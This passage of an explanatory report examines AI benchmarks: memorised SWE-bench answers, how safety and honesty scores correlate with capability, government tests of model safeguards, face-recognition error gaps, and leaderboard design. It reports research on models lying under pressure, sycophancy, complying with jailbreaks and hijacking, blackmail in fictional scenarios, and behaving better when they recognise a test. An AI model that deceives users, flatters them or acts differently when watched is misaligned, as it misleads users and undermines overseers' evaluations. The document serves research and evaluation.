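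The second reason was that models did have inside knowledge, because the projects are public and developers train models on public code. When OpenAI quoted part of the Django issue about missing usernames, GPT-5.2 reproduced the two-line fix from memory. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could also recite details of some fixes. GPT-5.2 gained 6.2 points on the benchmark by solving 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly, far more than the 0.9 points that Xu and colleagues attribute to luck.

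OpenAI had a commercial reason to play down this ranking, because Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. But OpenAI published examples that outsiders can check, and its own model was among those that had memorised answers.

OpenAI found tests that reject good patches, and METR found tests that accept bad ones. Both findings can be right because OpenAI started from problems that a model had failed, where overly strict tests are easy to find and overly lenient ones are not, while METR started mainly from patches that had passed. METR also had maintainers review failed patches for 27 issues, and for only one issue the tests had rejected a patch that the maintainers would have accepted.

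OpenAI at first recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which grades patches the same way. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then withdrew the recommendation because about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated review confirmed by researchers found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. Even if only 200 are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 56 of them.

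Some of those passes may have been undeserved. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The automated review put the figure at 4.1%.

Better tests would measure more accurately whether code works, but agent developers would still get no credit for readable or secure code. OpenAI also points to GDPVal, a benchmark in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade each result as a whole. METR's review takes a similar approach to software. If leaderboards ranked agents by how many of their patches maintainers would merge, agent developers would have a reason to work on readability and scope.

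Ranking agents by whether maintainers would merge their patches would be slow and partly subjective. METR's four maintainers had to read 343 patches to compare five models on 95 issues, and they rejected nearly a third of the patches that their own projects had merged. METR adds that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write and review more of the code. Such a ranking also wouldn't do much for security, because reviewers miss security holes too. Every vulnerability in SusVibes had entered a real project before anyone fixed it.

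## Safety and honesty measured across many models

A ranking's effect on a property it leaves out depends mainly on that property's correlation with the score, because the expected shift from picking the top scorer is proportional to that correlation. The studies of coding agents covered too few models to estimate that correlation. Other researchers have run safety tests on dozens of models, and their estimates of the correlation range from strongly positive to strongly negative, depending on the test.

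### Twelve capability tests in one number

For an early large comparison, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used 26 chat models of the time, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 capability tests, including mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the tests on the same scale.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. A model's result on this combination is its capability score. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the 12 tests.
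3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models did better on safety.

| Test | What counts as a good result | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
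| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally acceptable | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Jailbreaks, three kinds | Refusing harmful requests | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social bias | −0.37 |
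| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, three subjects | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

With 26 models, a correlation weaker than about 0.39 could easily be due to chance, so the results for bias and most of the jailbreaks show no clear relationship. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the models come from the same few families.

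The tests on which scores rose with capability mostly measure whether a model knows the right answer, while those on which scores fell include several that measure how it behaves. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction but advise against relying on it without checking the correlation with capability. Scores on WMDP fall with capability almost by definition, because the test counts correct answers about dangerous subjects as a bad result.

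The correlation for sycophancy was almost the same among base models, which have had only pretraining, so training on human preferences can't fully explain it. Perhaps a more capable model is better at working out what the user wants to hear.

### When a safety test repeats the capability score

The 12 capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore correlate with general capability about as closely as an ordinary capability test does, so they add little if you already know a model's capability score. A developer could improve both results by training a larger model and then advertise the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They want safety researchers to concentrate on problems that training larger models won't solve.

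The choice of metric can determine whether a test has this problem. On a multiple-choice exam, the chat models' accuracy correlated at 0.96 with calibration as measured by the Brier score, but at only 0.20 with calibration as measured by RMS calibration error, which is similar to the expected calibration error used for ImageNet. The correlations differ because the Brier score adds a second term to the squared calibration error, and this term shrinks as a model becomes more accurate.

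Suppose one model is right 90% of the time but always reports 80% confidence. Its Brier score is its squared calibration error, 0.1² = 0.01, plus the variance in whether its answers are right, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, for a total of 0.10. Another model is right 70% of the time and always reports 70%. Its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is worse.

A property can matter to users even if it correlates highly with capability. Competition over capability has produced models that are better at avoiding common misconceptions, which helps users who need that, but the improvement isn't evidence that the developer did any separate work on safety.

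### Telling a lie from a mistake

Developers often present TruthfulQA and similar tests as measures of honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) points out that these tests mainly measure knowledge. TruthfulQA scores at first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated more misconceptions, and then rose as models grew further. Neither trend shows whether models say things they believe to be false.

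MASK, the honesty test in xAI's model cards, separates honesty from accuracy by comparing what a model says under pressure, such as when asked to write a press statement, with what it says when asked neutrally. The full set has 1,500 examples, each about a fact that researchers can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). The researchers ask the neutral question three times, and if the fact has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions. Another language model extracts the answer from each reply, and a program compares the answers. If the model dodges the question under pressure or has no consistent belief, the example counts as neither a lie nor an honest answer.

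The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model does not lie. Accuracy compares the model's belief with the truth, so a model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was 15% and says so under pressure is honest but inaccurate.

The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic verdicts 86.4% of the time. They also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had just lied, and its answers matched the verdicts 83.6% of the time.

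Among ten leading models, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models of different sizes, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.87) but to score lower on honesty (correlation −0.60).

The fall in honesty is partly an artefact, because a model with little knowledge has few beliefs to contradict. The small Llama 3.2 1B lied in only 13.1% of examples, but it was explicitly honest in only 13.9%. When Ren and colleagues excluded examples in which a model had no consistent belief, the correlation was still negative but weaker. Under a stricter measure, which counts a lie if the model lies in any of ten attempts, the same exclusion left no correlation.

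The paper's full results let us compare models of different sizes from the same developer and generation. The last column of this table for Qwen2.5 is a new calculation that excludes evasions and missing beliefs.

| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy | Honest | Lies | Lies as a share of lies and honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.8% | 15.9% | 15.4% | 49% |
| 1.5 | 28.8% | 25.7% | 26.9% | 51% |
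| 3 | 46.8% | 30.7% | 33.8% | 52% |
| 7 | 51.6% | 28.9% | 39.0% | 57% |
| 14 | 64.4% | 26.5% | 47.7% | 64% |
| 32 | 63.7% | 28.7% | 43.9% | 60% |
| 72 | 66.0% | 23.2% | 49.2% | 68% |

Larger Qwen2.5 models tended to lie more even when counting only clear answers to questions on which they held a belief. But in the Llama 3.1 family, the share of lies rose from 23.5% for the smallest model to 43.5% for the middle one, then fell to 28.0% for the largest. The largest Qwen1.5 model also lied less than the next largest. Ren and colleagues conclude that honesty depends on design and fine-tuning as well as scale. Even adding an instruction to be honest improved the honesty scores of two Llama 2 models, by 12.2% and 8.8%.

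### Results for newer models

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *Safety, or Just Capability?* with up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, most of which can act as agents. They later extended two of the safety tests to about 40 models. Their capability score combines two exams, MMLU and GPQA.

| What they measured | Correlation with capability, 20 or 21 models | Correlation with capability, 40 or 41 models |
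|---|---|---|
| Success at customer-service tasks | 0.60 | Not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 | 0.34 |

Capability predicted how useful a model was but did not consistently predict how safe it was. The differences between the two groups of models are small enough to be due to chance, so they don't show that safety is improving.

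The study also shows that small samples can mislead. Among the first seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour by other agents were more willing to carry out harmful tasks themselves (correlation −0.64), but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The exact reversal between security and working features deserves even more caution because it comes from only four coding models.

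A model can also score as safe because it is less capable, as it can on MASK. AgentHarm, the test of harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe, and Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest of the 18 models, scored as the safest.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and Arena rating. In *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for models used in education, six models had overall scores too close to tell apart, but their safety scores spanned 19.5 points. The correlation between safety and general capability was −0.35 across nine models, which is too few to conclude much from.

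If the correlation really is close to zero, picking the top-ranked model is on average no safer than picking one at random, and the result could vary widely. Among the more capable models in Wang and colleagues' larger group, scores for avoiding blackmail and leaks ranged from 0.01 to 1.00, the best possible.

### How researchers build safety tests

A weak correlation can also mean that the safety test is poor. One of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, R-Judge, asks models to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that labels everything unsafe has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, and its F1 is

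2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69.

Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. The correlation with MMLU also depended on the metric. It was 0.76 for F1 and 0.16 for the share of safe records labeled correctly.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found more general weaknesses:

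- 81% test only for risks that the designers had defined beforehand, for instance with a fixed list of jailbreaks.
- 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of responses that pass or fail.
- Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between degrees of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.
- Only 34% state which risks they leave out.

A pass rate is also a poor guide to how often a model will fail in use. Suppose a test has equal numbers of two kinds of harmful request. One model complies with 1% of the first kind and 9% of the second, and another does the reverse, so both fail on 5% of the test. If 99% of the harmful requests from real users are of the first kind, the first model will comply with about 1.1% of all harmful requests and the second with about 8.9%. The first model could still be more dangerous if the rare requests are for help with weapons. Yu and colleagues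 recommend estimating how common and how serious each kind of failure is, and warn that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

Wang and colleagues checked whether their results were random by splitting their tests in half. For every test with many questions, the two halves ranked the models almost identically. The blackmail and leaking scenarios agreed only moderately, so the correlations for that test are less reliable. But even a consistent test can measure the wrong thing, and some models recognise tests and may behave better in them than in ordinary use.

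### Official comparisons of safeguards

Governments have begun to test safeguards. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions from an attacker. With a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

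The announcement had a political purpose and quotes the commerce secretary as concluding that "American AI dominates", though gaps this large are unlikely to come from presentation alone. A bigger problem for this question is that the comparison doesn't hold capability constant, since the best US model also solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes two models with more closely matched scores. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both Chinese models that anyone can download, scored 75.3% and 73.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 91.4% and 90.4% on GPQA. But GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open models in the assessment, and it answered fewer sensitive questions about biology.

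GLM-5.2's overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, an American model released six months earlier, but its safeguards were mixed. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but never refused to develop software exploits when working as an agent. It also answered far more of the sensitive biology questions than the newer American models that CAISI used for comparison. CAISI tested those models with all their developers' usual safeguards, and the Chinese models without any added safeguards, as someone who downloads them would use them. This comparison is fair to a buyer but doesn't isolate what each model learned in training.

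Z.ai had published capability results for GLM-5.2 but none for safeguards or resistance to hijacking. So buyers could not have learned from the developer that the model did better than its Chinese rivals on these properties but worse than American models on some of them.

Later in July 2026, the joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, outperformed GLM-5.2 at hacking tasks. It had the same weakness, in that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting them.

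### Comparing models from the same developer

Nearly all these correlations mix models from different companies, which differ in budget, safety policy and release dates. Suppose developer A's two models score 60 and 70 on capability and 80 and 75 on safety. Developer B spends more on everything, and its two models score 80 and 90 on capability and 95 and 90 on safety. Across the four models, the correlation between capability and safety is 0.71, but each developer's more capable model scores lower on safety.

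*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, attacks succeeded less often where a model did better on a knowledge exam (correlation −0.47). The correlation shrank to −0.03 once the researchers removed the average for each model and each language, so the original figure came almost entirely from some models and some languages having better results on both measures. But this adjustment removes too much for a study of selection, because developers select on the differences between models.

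A developer's country can matter too. On *ELBench*, Chinese general-purpose models led on safety and the three American models were among the bottom four, the opposite of CAISI's findings about DeepSeek. The two organisations tested for different things, and each developer had presumably prepared for the risks its own customers and government cared about.

Comparing models from the same developer holds much of this constant. Wang and colleagues had at least four models from each of six developers. Within these groups, the correlation with capability averaged −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.26 for resisting jailbreaks, and its sign differed between developers. If the same correlations held among 27 candidates for a release, picking the most capable would lower the first property by about 0.3 standard deviations and raise the second by about 0.5. After adjusting for capability,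 differences between developers accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in the first property and more than half in the second. This suggests that developers' policies affect safety, but the evidence is tentative because there were so few models per developer.

Honesty doesn't change consistently between successive releases either. On MASK, the share of lies fell from 33.4% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while accuracy rose slightly. The share of lies rose between xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 4.1. Neither change isolates the effect of choosing models by score.

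As with Grok 4.1, results for the rejected candidates are missing. Released models are a poor substitute because a developer may have discarded high-scoring candidates that failed its safety checks, which would hide any tendency for higher-scoring candidates to be less safe. With data on 27 candidates from one release, the standard error of the correlation would be about 0.2, small enough to detect only a fairly strong relationship. Combining four releases of that size would halve the error.

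## Face analysis before and after error rates by group were published

Publishing results on a neglected property could push developers to improve it. The best test of this so far involved face analysis software. Researchers measured the error rates of several companies' products for different groups of people, published the results, and then measured the products again.

The studies cover two kinds of software. Sex classification, which the companies call gender classification, predicts from a single photograph whether someone is male or female. Face recognition compares photographs to check whether they show the same person. The two work differently, so a company can fix one and leave the other unchanged.

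### How an average hides a gap

Suppose a test has 900 photographs of people from group A and 100 of people from group B. One classifier gets 1% of group A and 31% of group B wrong, which makes 9 + 31 = 40 errors and an accuracy of 96%. Another gets 5% of each group wrong, which makes 50 errors and an accuracy of 95%. A ranking by accuracy puts the first classifier above the second, although its error rate on group B is about six times as high.

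The mix of photographs also determines how much a developer can raise its overall accuracy by reducing errors for each group. In this test, cutting group B's error rate by 10 points raises accuracy by only one point. At least one real benchmark was more lopsided. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, which the US standards agency NIST had released in 2015, while lighter-skinned men made up 59.4%. On a test with that mix, cutting the error rate for darker-skinned women by 10 points would have raised accuracy by less than half a point.

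### Gender Shades

To make a more balanced test, Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers grouped the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through sex classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. The table shows the error rates.

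| Company | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the people in the test but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. The overall error rates were as high as they were only because the test was balanced. With IJB-A's mix of people, Microsoft's error rates for the four groups would have averaged 2.2% instead of 6.3%.

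Microsoft's classifier got 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in the South African portraits wrong and made no other errors on that set. Those portraits had a similar resolution to the European ones, so poor photographs seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, although the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru did not establish the cause, but they suggest that darker skin may go along with facial shapes or styles that were rare in the training data.

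None of the three companies' documentation gave results on a public benchmark for this task, so the companies weren't competing for a place on a leaderboard. The case is therefore evidence about the effect of publishing error rates by group, not about how the gap between groups arose.

### The retest

The three companies received the paper in December 2017, and their names became public in February 2018. That August, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the companies' latest products and also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not covered (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). None of the five companies had received the portraits.

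| Company | Named in 2018? | Everyone | Darker women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.3% → 0.5% | 20.8% → 1.5% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 10.0% → 1.6% | 34.5% → 4.1% | 0.8% → 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% → 4.4% | 34.7% → 17.0% | 0.3% → 0.3% |
| Amazon | No | Unknown → 8.7% | Unknown → 31.4% | Unknown → 0.0% |
| Kairos | No | Unknown → 6.6% | Unknown → 22.5% | Unknown → 0.0% |

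All three named companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. Overall accuracy rose as the gap between groups shrank, and about 70% of Microsoft's overall gain came from better accuracy on darker-skinned women.

Amazon and Kairos make this close to a controlled comparison. If sex classifiers had been getting better everywhere, theirs should have been about as good as the others by August 2018. The main weakness is that nobody had tested them in 2017, so their progress is unknown, though they probably improved less. IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 points, the smallest improvement among the named companies. If Amazon had improved by that much, it would have started at 49%, about the error rate of random guessing. Kairos would have started at 40%, higher than the starting rate of any named company.

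The comparison also differs from an experiment because nobody chose at random which companies to name. Raji and Buolamwini picked Amazon after learning that police were using its face recognition. They picked Kairos because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, so the publicity had already reached it. *Gender Shades* also contained enough information for a company to rebuild the test set and tune its product to those portraits. Even so, this evidence is stronger than the evidence for hallucination rates, which fell at some AI developers after publication, because that evidence has no comparison group.

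A company could still publish a lower error rate of its own. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its replica of the test, compared with 17.0% in the retest, but it counted only the answers that its classifier gave with more than 99% confidence.

### Whether the improvement spread

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) compared systems from Microsoft and Amazon, which earlier audits had named, with Clarifai's, which no audit had covered. The systems were tested in October 2019 on several tasks, using photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group accuracy.

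| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sex | 0.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 |
| Estimating age to within eight years | 29.5 | 29.1 | 11.2 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.0 | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.9 | 6.7 | 10.5 |

Amazon's result strengthens the case that naming a company matters. Its gap in sex classification was 31 points when it was part of the comparison group. Nine months after *Actionable Auditing* named it, the gap was half a point. The later test used different photographs, of celebrities, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But those photographs can't all have been easy, because Clarifai had a gap of 19 points on them.

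The improvement didn't clearly reach other tasks. Microsoft and Amazon had gaps of about 29 points in estimating age, and Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may motivate companies to fix only the task the audit reports on. That is plausible, but there are no earlier figures for age, so those gaps could have been shrinking too. Each group also had only 20 people, so a few celebrities who look young for their age could change the result considerably. Clarifai's gap was smaller, but its overall accuracy on age was the lowest, at 55%.

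NIST now tests age estimation as well. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that both average errors and differences between groups were falling among the newest algorithms. The report doesn't establish that publishing error rates by group caused the improvement.

Fixing the published gap may have reduced privacy, which error rates by group don't measure. The companies gave few details, but statements from Microsoft and IBM suggest that they relied on more varied training data. IBM also built a dataset of diverse faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had not agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

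### NIST and face recognition

*Gender Shades* did not test face recognition, although people often cited it as if it had. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) examined whether recognition had similar problems.

A recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. If the similarity reaches a threshold, the system reports a match. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and a false positive is a match between photographs of two different people. Most systems use the same threshold for everyone, which can produce very different error rates for different groups.

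Face recognition had become much more accurate overall by 2018, when NIST found that 0.2% of searches failed to find a person who was in the database, down from 4% in 2014. NIST's 2019 report broke down the errors of 189 algorithms from 99 developers by sex, age, and race or country of birth. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

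With good photographs, false positives were most common for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter. Grother and colleagues could not detect any gap in false positives between groups in some very accurate algorithms for searching databases, so high accuracy does not require large gaps.

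NIST has continued to publish results by group, and the gaps are still large for many algorithms. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives an example in which false alarms were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. Part of this gap comes from the test database, which contains more than three times as many East Asian women and so offers more chances for a mistaken match. Adjusting proportionally for this difference would still leave a factor of about 60. In another example, no group had more than three times the rate of Eastern European women.

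Grother (2026), in the June talk *Face Recognition*, says that false positive rates still differ by group for most of the algorithms NIST receives. Among men aged 20 to 35, one algorithm from the company Innovatrics wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs from Eastern Europe and 1 in 1,550 pairs from West Africa. If a shop used it to compare each visitor with a watchlist of 100 other men of his age and region, an Eastern European visitor would have about a 0.4% chance of setting off a false alarm, and a West African visitor about 6%.

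In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the leaders had changed but the differences between groups persisted. Publishing error rates by group has not closed the gap across the industry, although some developers have made theirs small. It is less clear whether the leaders as a group have narrowed their gaps, because the published examples involve different algorithms and tests. Finding out would require applying the same measure to each year's leading algorithms since 2019.

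### Why publication worked better for sex classification

*Gender Shades* named three competing companies, gave one easily understood number for each group, and got coverage in the New York Times. Raji and Buolamwini argue that naming several competitors at once matters because if one responds, the others risk falling behind.

NIST names developers too, but its results are much harder to take in. The 2019 report came with more than 1,200 pages of charts. NIST's leaderboard for database searches has seven tabs, two of which show errors by sex and region of birth. The tab that opens first lists the most accurate algorithm from each developer. For algorithms that compare two photographs, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists results for 50 combinations of region, age and sex, summarised in several ways.

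These summaries can disagree. One is the worst group's error rate divided by that of the best group. Another is the worst group's rate divided by the geometric mean, which for four groups is the fourth root of the product of their rates. Consider two algorithms with these false positives per 100,000 comparisons:

| | Four groups' rates | Worst ÷ best | Worst ÷ geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 1, 1, 1, 16 | 16 | 8 |
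| Algorithm B | 1, 1, 16, 16 | 16 | 4 |

Algorithm B is worse than algorithm A for one group and no better for the others, yet it ties with A on one measure and looks twice as fair on the other. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports on research that similarly concluded that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias in these systems. A company can also choose whichever measure suits it.

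Some vendors compete on fairness. The French company Idemia advertised in 2023 that it had the fairest of the 100 most accurate algorithms for comparing two photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia asserts top results for biometric performance across modalities in NIST tests*. Grother advises buyers to avoid algorithms whose false positive rates vary between groups and to press developers for a fix. If buyers follow that advice, fairness will affect sales even if the main ranking leaves it out.

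The technology may also explain part of the difference. Sex classification has only two possible answers, while recognition has to tell apart people who look alike, and NIST notes that false positives occur even with perfect photographs. *Gender Shades* named rival companies, reported simple numbers and drew publicity, and it also tested an easier task, so nobody can say how much each of these factors contributed.

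Publicity also affected how companies sold the technology. During the protests over racial justice in June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its product until a federal law regulated the technology.

The published error rates still leave out what people do with a match. Many police investigations use no similarity threshold, so the algorithm always returns a fixed number of candidates, even if the right person isn't in the database. The outcome depends on the officers who review them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant and was held for 11 hours over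 a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

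## Leaderboards that report many metrics by choice

The face analysis companies responded after outsiders published a neglected error rate. Other researchers have tried to make reporting several such numbers a routine part of releasing and ranking models, but developers were free to ignore all of these schemes.

### Model cards and adjustable weights

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model, explaining what the model is for and how well it works under different conditions. The idea follows the logic of *Gender Shades*, which Gebru co-wrote. One of the original examples, for a smile detector, listed separate error rates by age and sex.

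xAI, OpenAI and other large developers now publish model cards or similar documents with major releases. But each developer chooses its own tests, so their cards often can't be compared. A card also has no effect on a model's rank. Grok 4.1 came first on Arena despite the higher sycophancy rate in its card.

Dynaboard, which researchers at Facebook launched in 2021, included metrics other than accuracy in the ranking itself. Developers uploaded their models, and the platform measured accuracy, speed, memory use, robustness and fairness. To combine metrics with different units, it converted each one to points of accuracy, based on an estimate of how much that metric typically worsened for each extra point. If an extra point of accuracy typically required half a gigabyte more memory, saving a gigabyte counted as two points. Users could change the weights to get their own ranking.

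A phone maker and a hospital could therefore get different rankings from the same results. Most visitors probably keep the default weights, though, so a developer would only need to do well at those. Facebook's parent company later handed the platform to MLCommons, an industry consortium.

### HELM

The most ambitious scheme was HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which came from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) in November 2022. CRFM's *Language Models are Changing AI* (2022) presented it as a continually updated "map for the world of language models". HELM had 16 core tasks and seven kinds of metric, according to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*. The metrics were accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

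The successor for general use, a year later, covered only capabilities. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, describe the original as comprehensive but "quite heavyweight", and give a reason for each cut:

- They dropped calibration because many newer models no longer revealed the probabilities behind their answers.
- They dropped robustness and fairness, which had required altering each question several times, because the original results on both were closely correlated with accuracy.
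- They left safety to a separate benchmark, which they were developing with MLCommons.

These are sensible ways to save money, but the first lets developers remove a property from a leaderboard, whatever their motive, by withholding the data needed to measure it. Asking models to state their confidence, as Rabanser and colleagues did with agents, only partly solves the problem, because a stated confidence can differ from the underlying probability.

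The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a correlation across many companies' models may not hold among one company's candidates for release. For example, a separate robustness score would have helped someone choose among the 50 copies of one ImageNet network, which had nearly the same ordinary accuracy.

HELM Lite ranked models by mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on a test, averaged over all the tests. GPT-4 came first overall, but the much smaller Yi 34B was best at answering questions about stories, and Llama 2 70B was best at answering factual questions from memory.

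Later HELM leaderboards ranked models by their mean score instead. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) includes one safety test among its seven, so safety makes up a seventh of a model's mean. Arabic.AI, which helped produce the leaderboard, also has the top model on it.

HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* rules out new evaluations on its leaderboards from 1 June 2026, though volunteers still maintain the software. Models released after that date, including GPT-6 Astra, will therefore not appear on the leaderboards.

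### Libra-Leaderboard

HELM's designers eventually separated safety from capability, but *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) combined them in a way meant to reward balance between the two. Its first release covered 26 models from 14 organisations and used 57 safety datasets. The datasets included harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a model couldn't get a perfect safety score by refusing everything.

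If *x* is a model's safety score and *y* its capability score, both between 0 and 1, its overall score is

1 − √(((1 − *x*)² + (1 − *y*)²) / 2).

This formula measures how close the model comes to being perfect on both. Because it squares each shortfall, one large shortfall counts more than two medium ones with the same total. The table uses two invented models to compare the formula with the two rules that Li and colleagues rejected.

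| | Safety | Capability | Simple average | Root mean square | Libra score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided model | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.775 | 0.795 | 0.715 |
| Balanced model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

The lopsided model wins under both rejected rules and loses under Libra's. Its developer also has a strong reason to work on safety, because an extra point of safety would raise the Libra score by about 0.70 points, while an extra point of capability would raise it by only 0.09. These gains are proportional to the model's shortfalls, which are 0.40 in safety and 0.05 in capability.

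A score that rewards balance between safety and capability can still reward capability gains more than safety gains. In Libra's first results, safety scores ran from 55% to 90%, while some capability scores were below 30%. For a model with 70% on safety and 40% on capability, a point of capability raises the overall score twice as much as a point of safety. The average model scored above 90% on about a third of the safety datasets, and adding more datasets that easy would raise safety scores and weaken the incentive to improve safety.

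The safety score is an average, so it can hide a serious weakness. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest average, 90%, but scored only 25% on keeping its hidden instructions from users who tried to extract them. GPT-4o averaged 88% and scored 85% on that test.

### Why organisations want one number

The people who use single scores have practical reasons for them. Spangher, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Estimate*, most of whom work at Google, describe a measure that is in wide use inside their company. They give four reasons for wanting one number for quality:

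- Senior managers have to decide which of several models to invest in.
- Plotting quality against speed shows where the company lacks a good model at a given speed.
- Engineers who adapt a small model to one purpose need to know if it has become worse at everything else.
- Teams that test many versions need a quick and cheap way to compare them.

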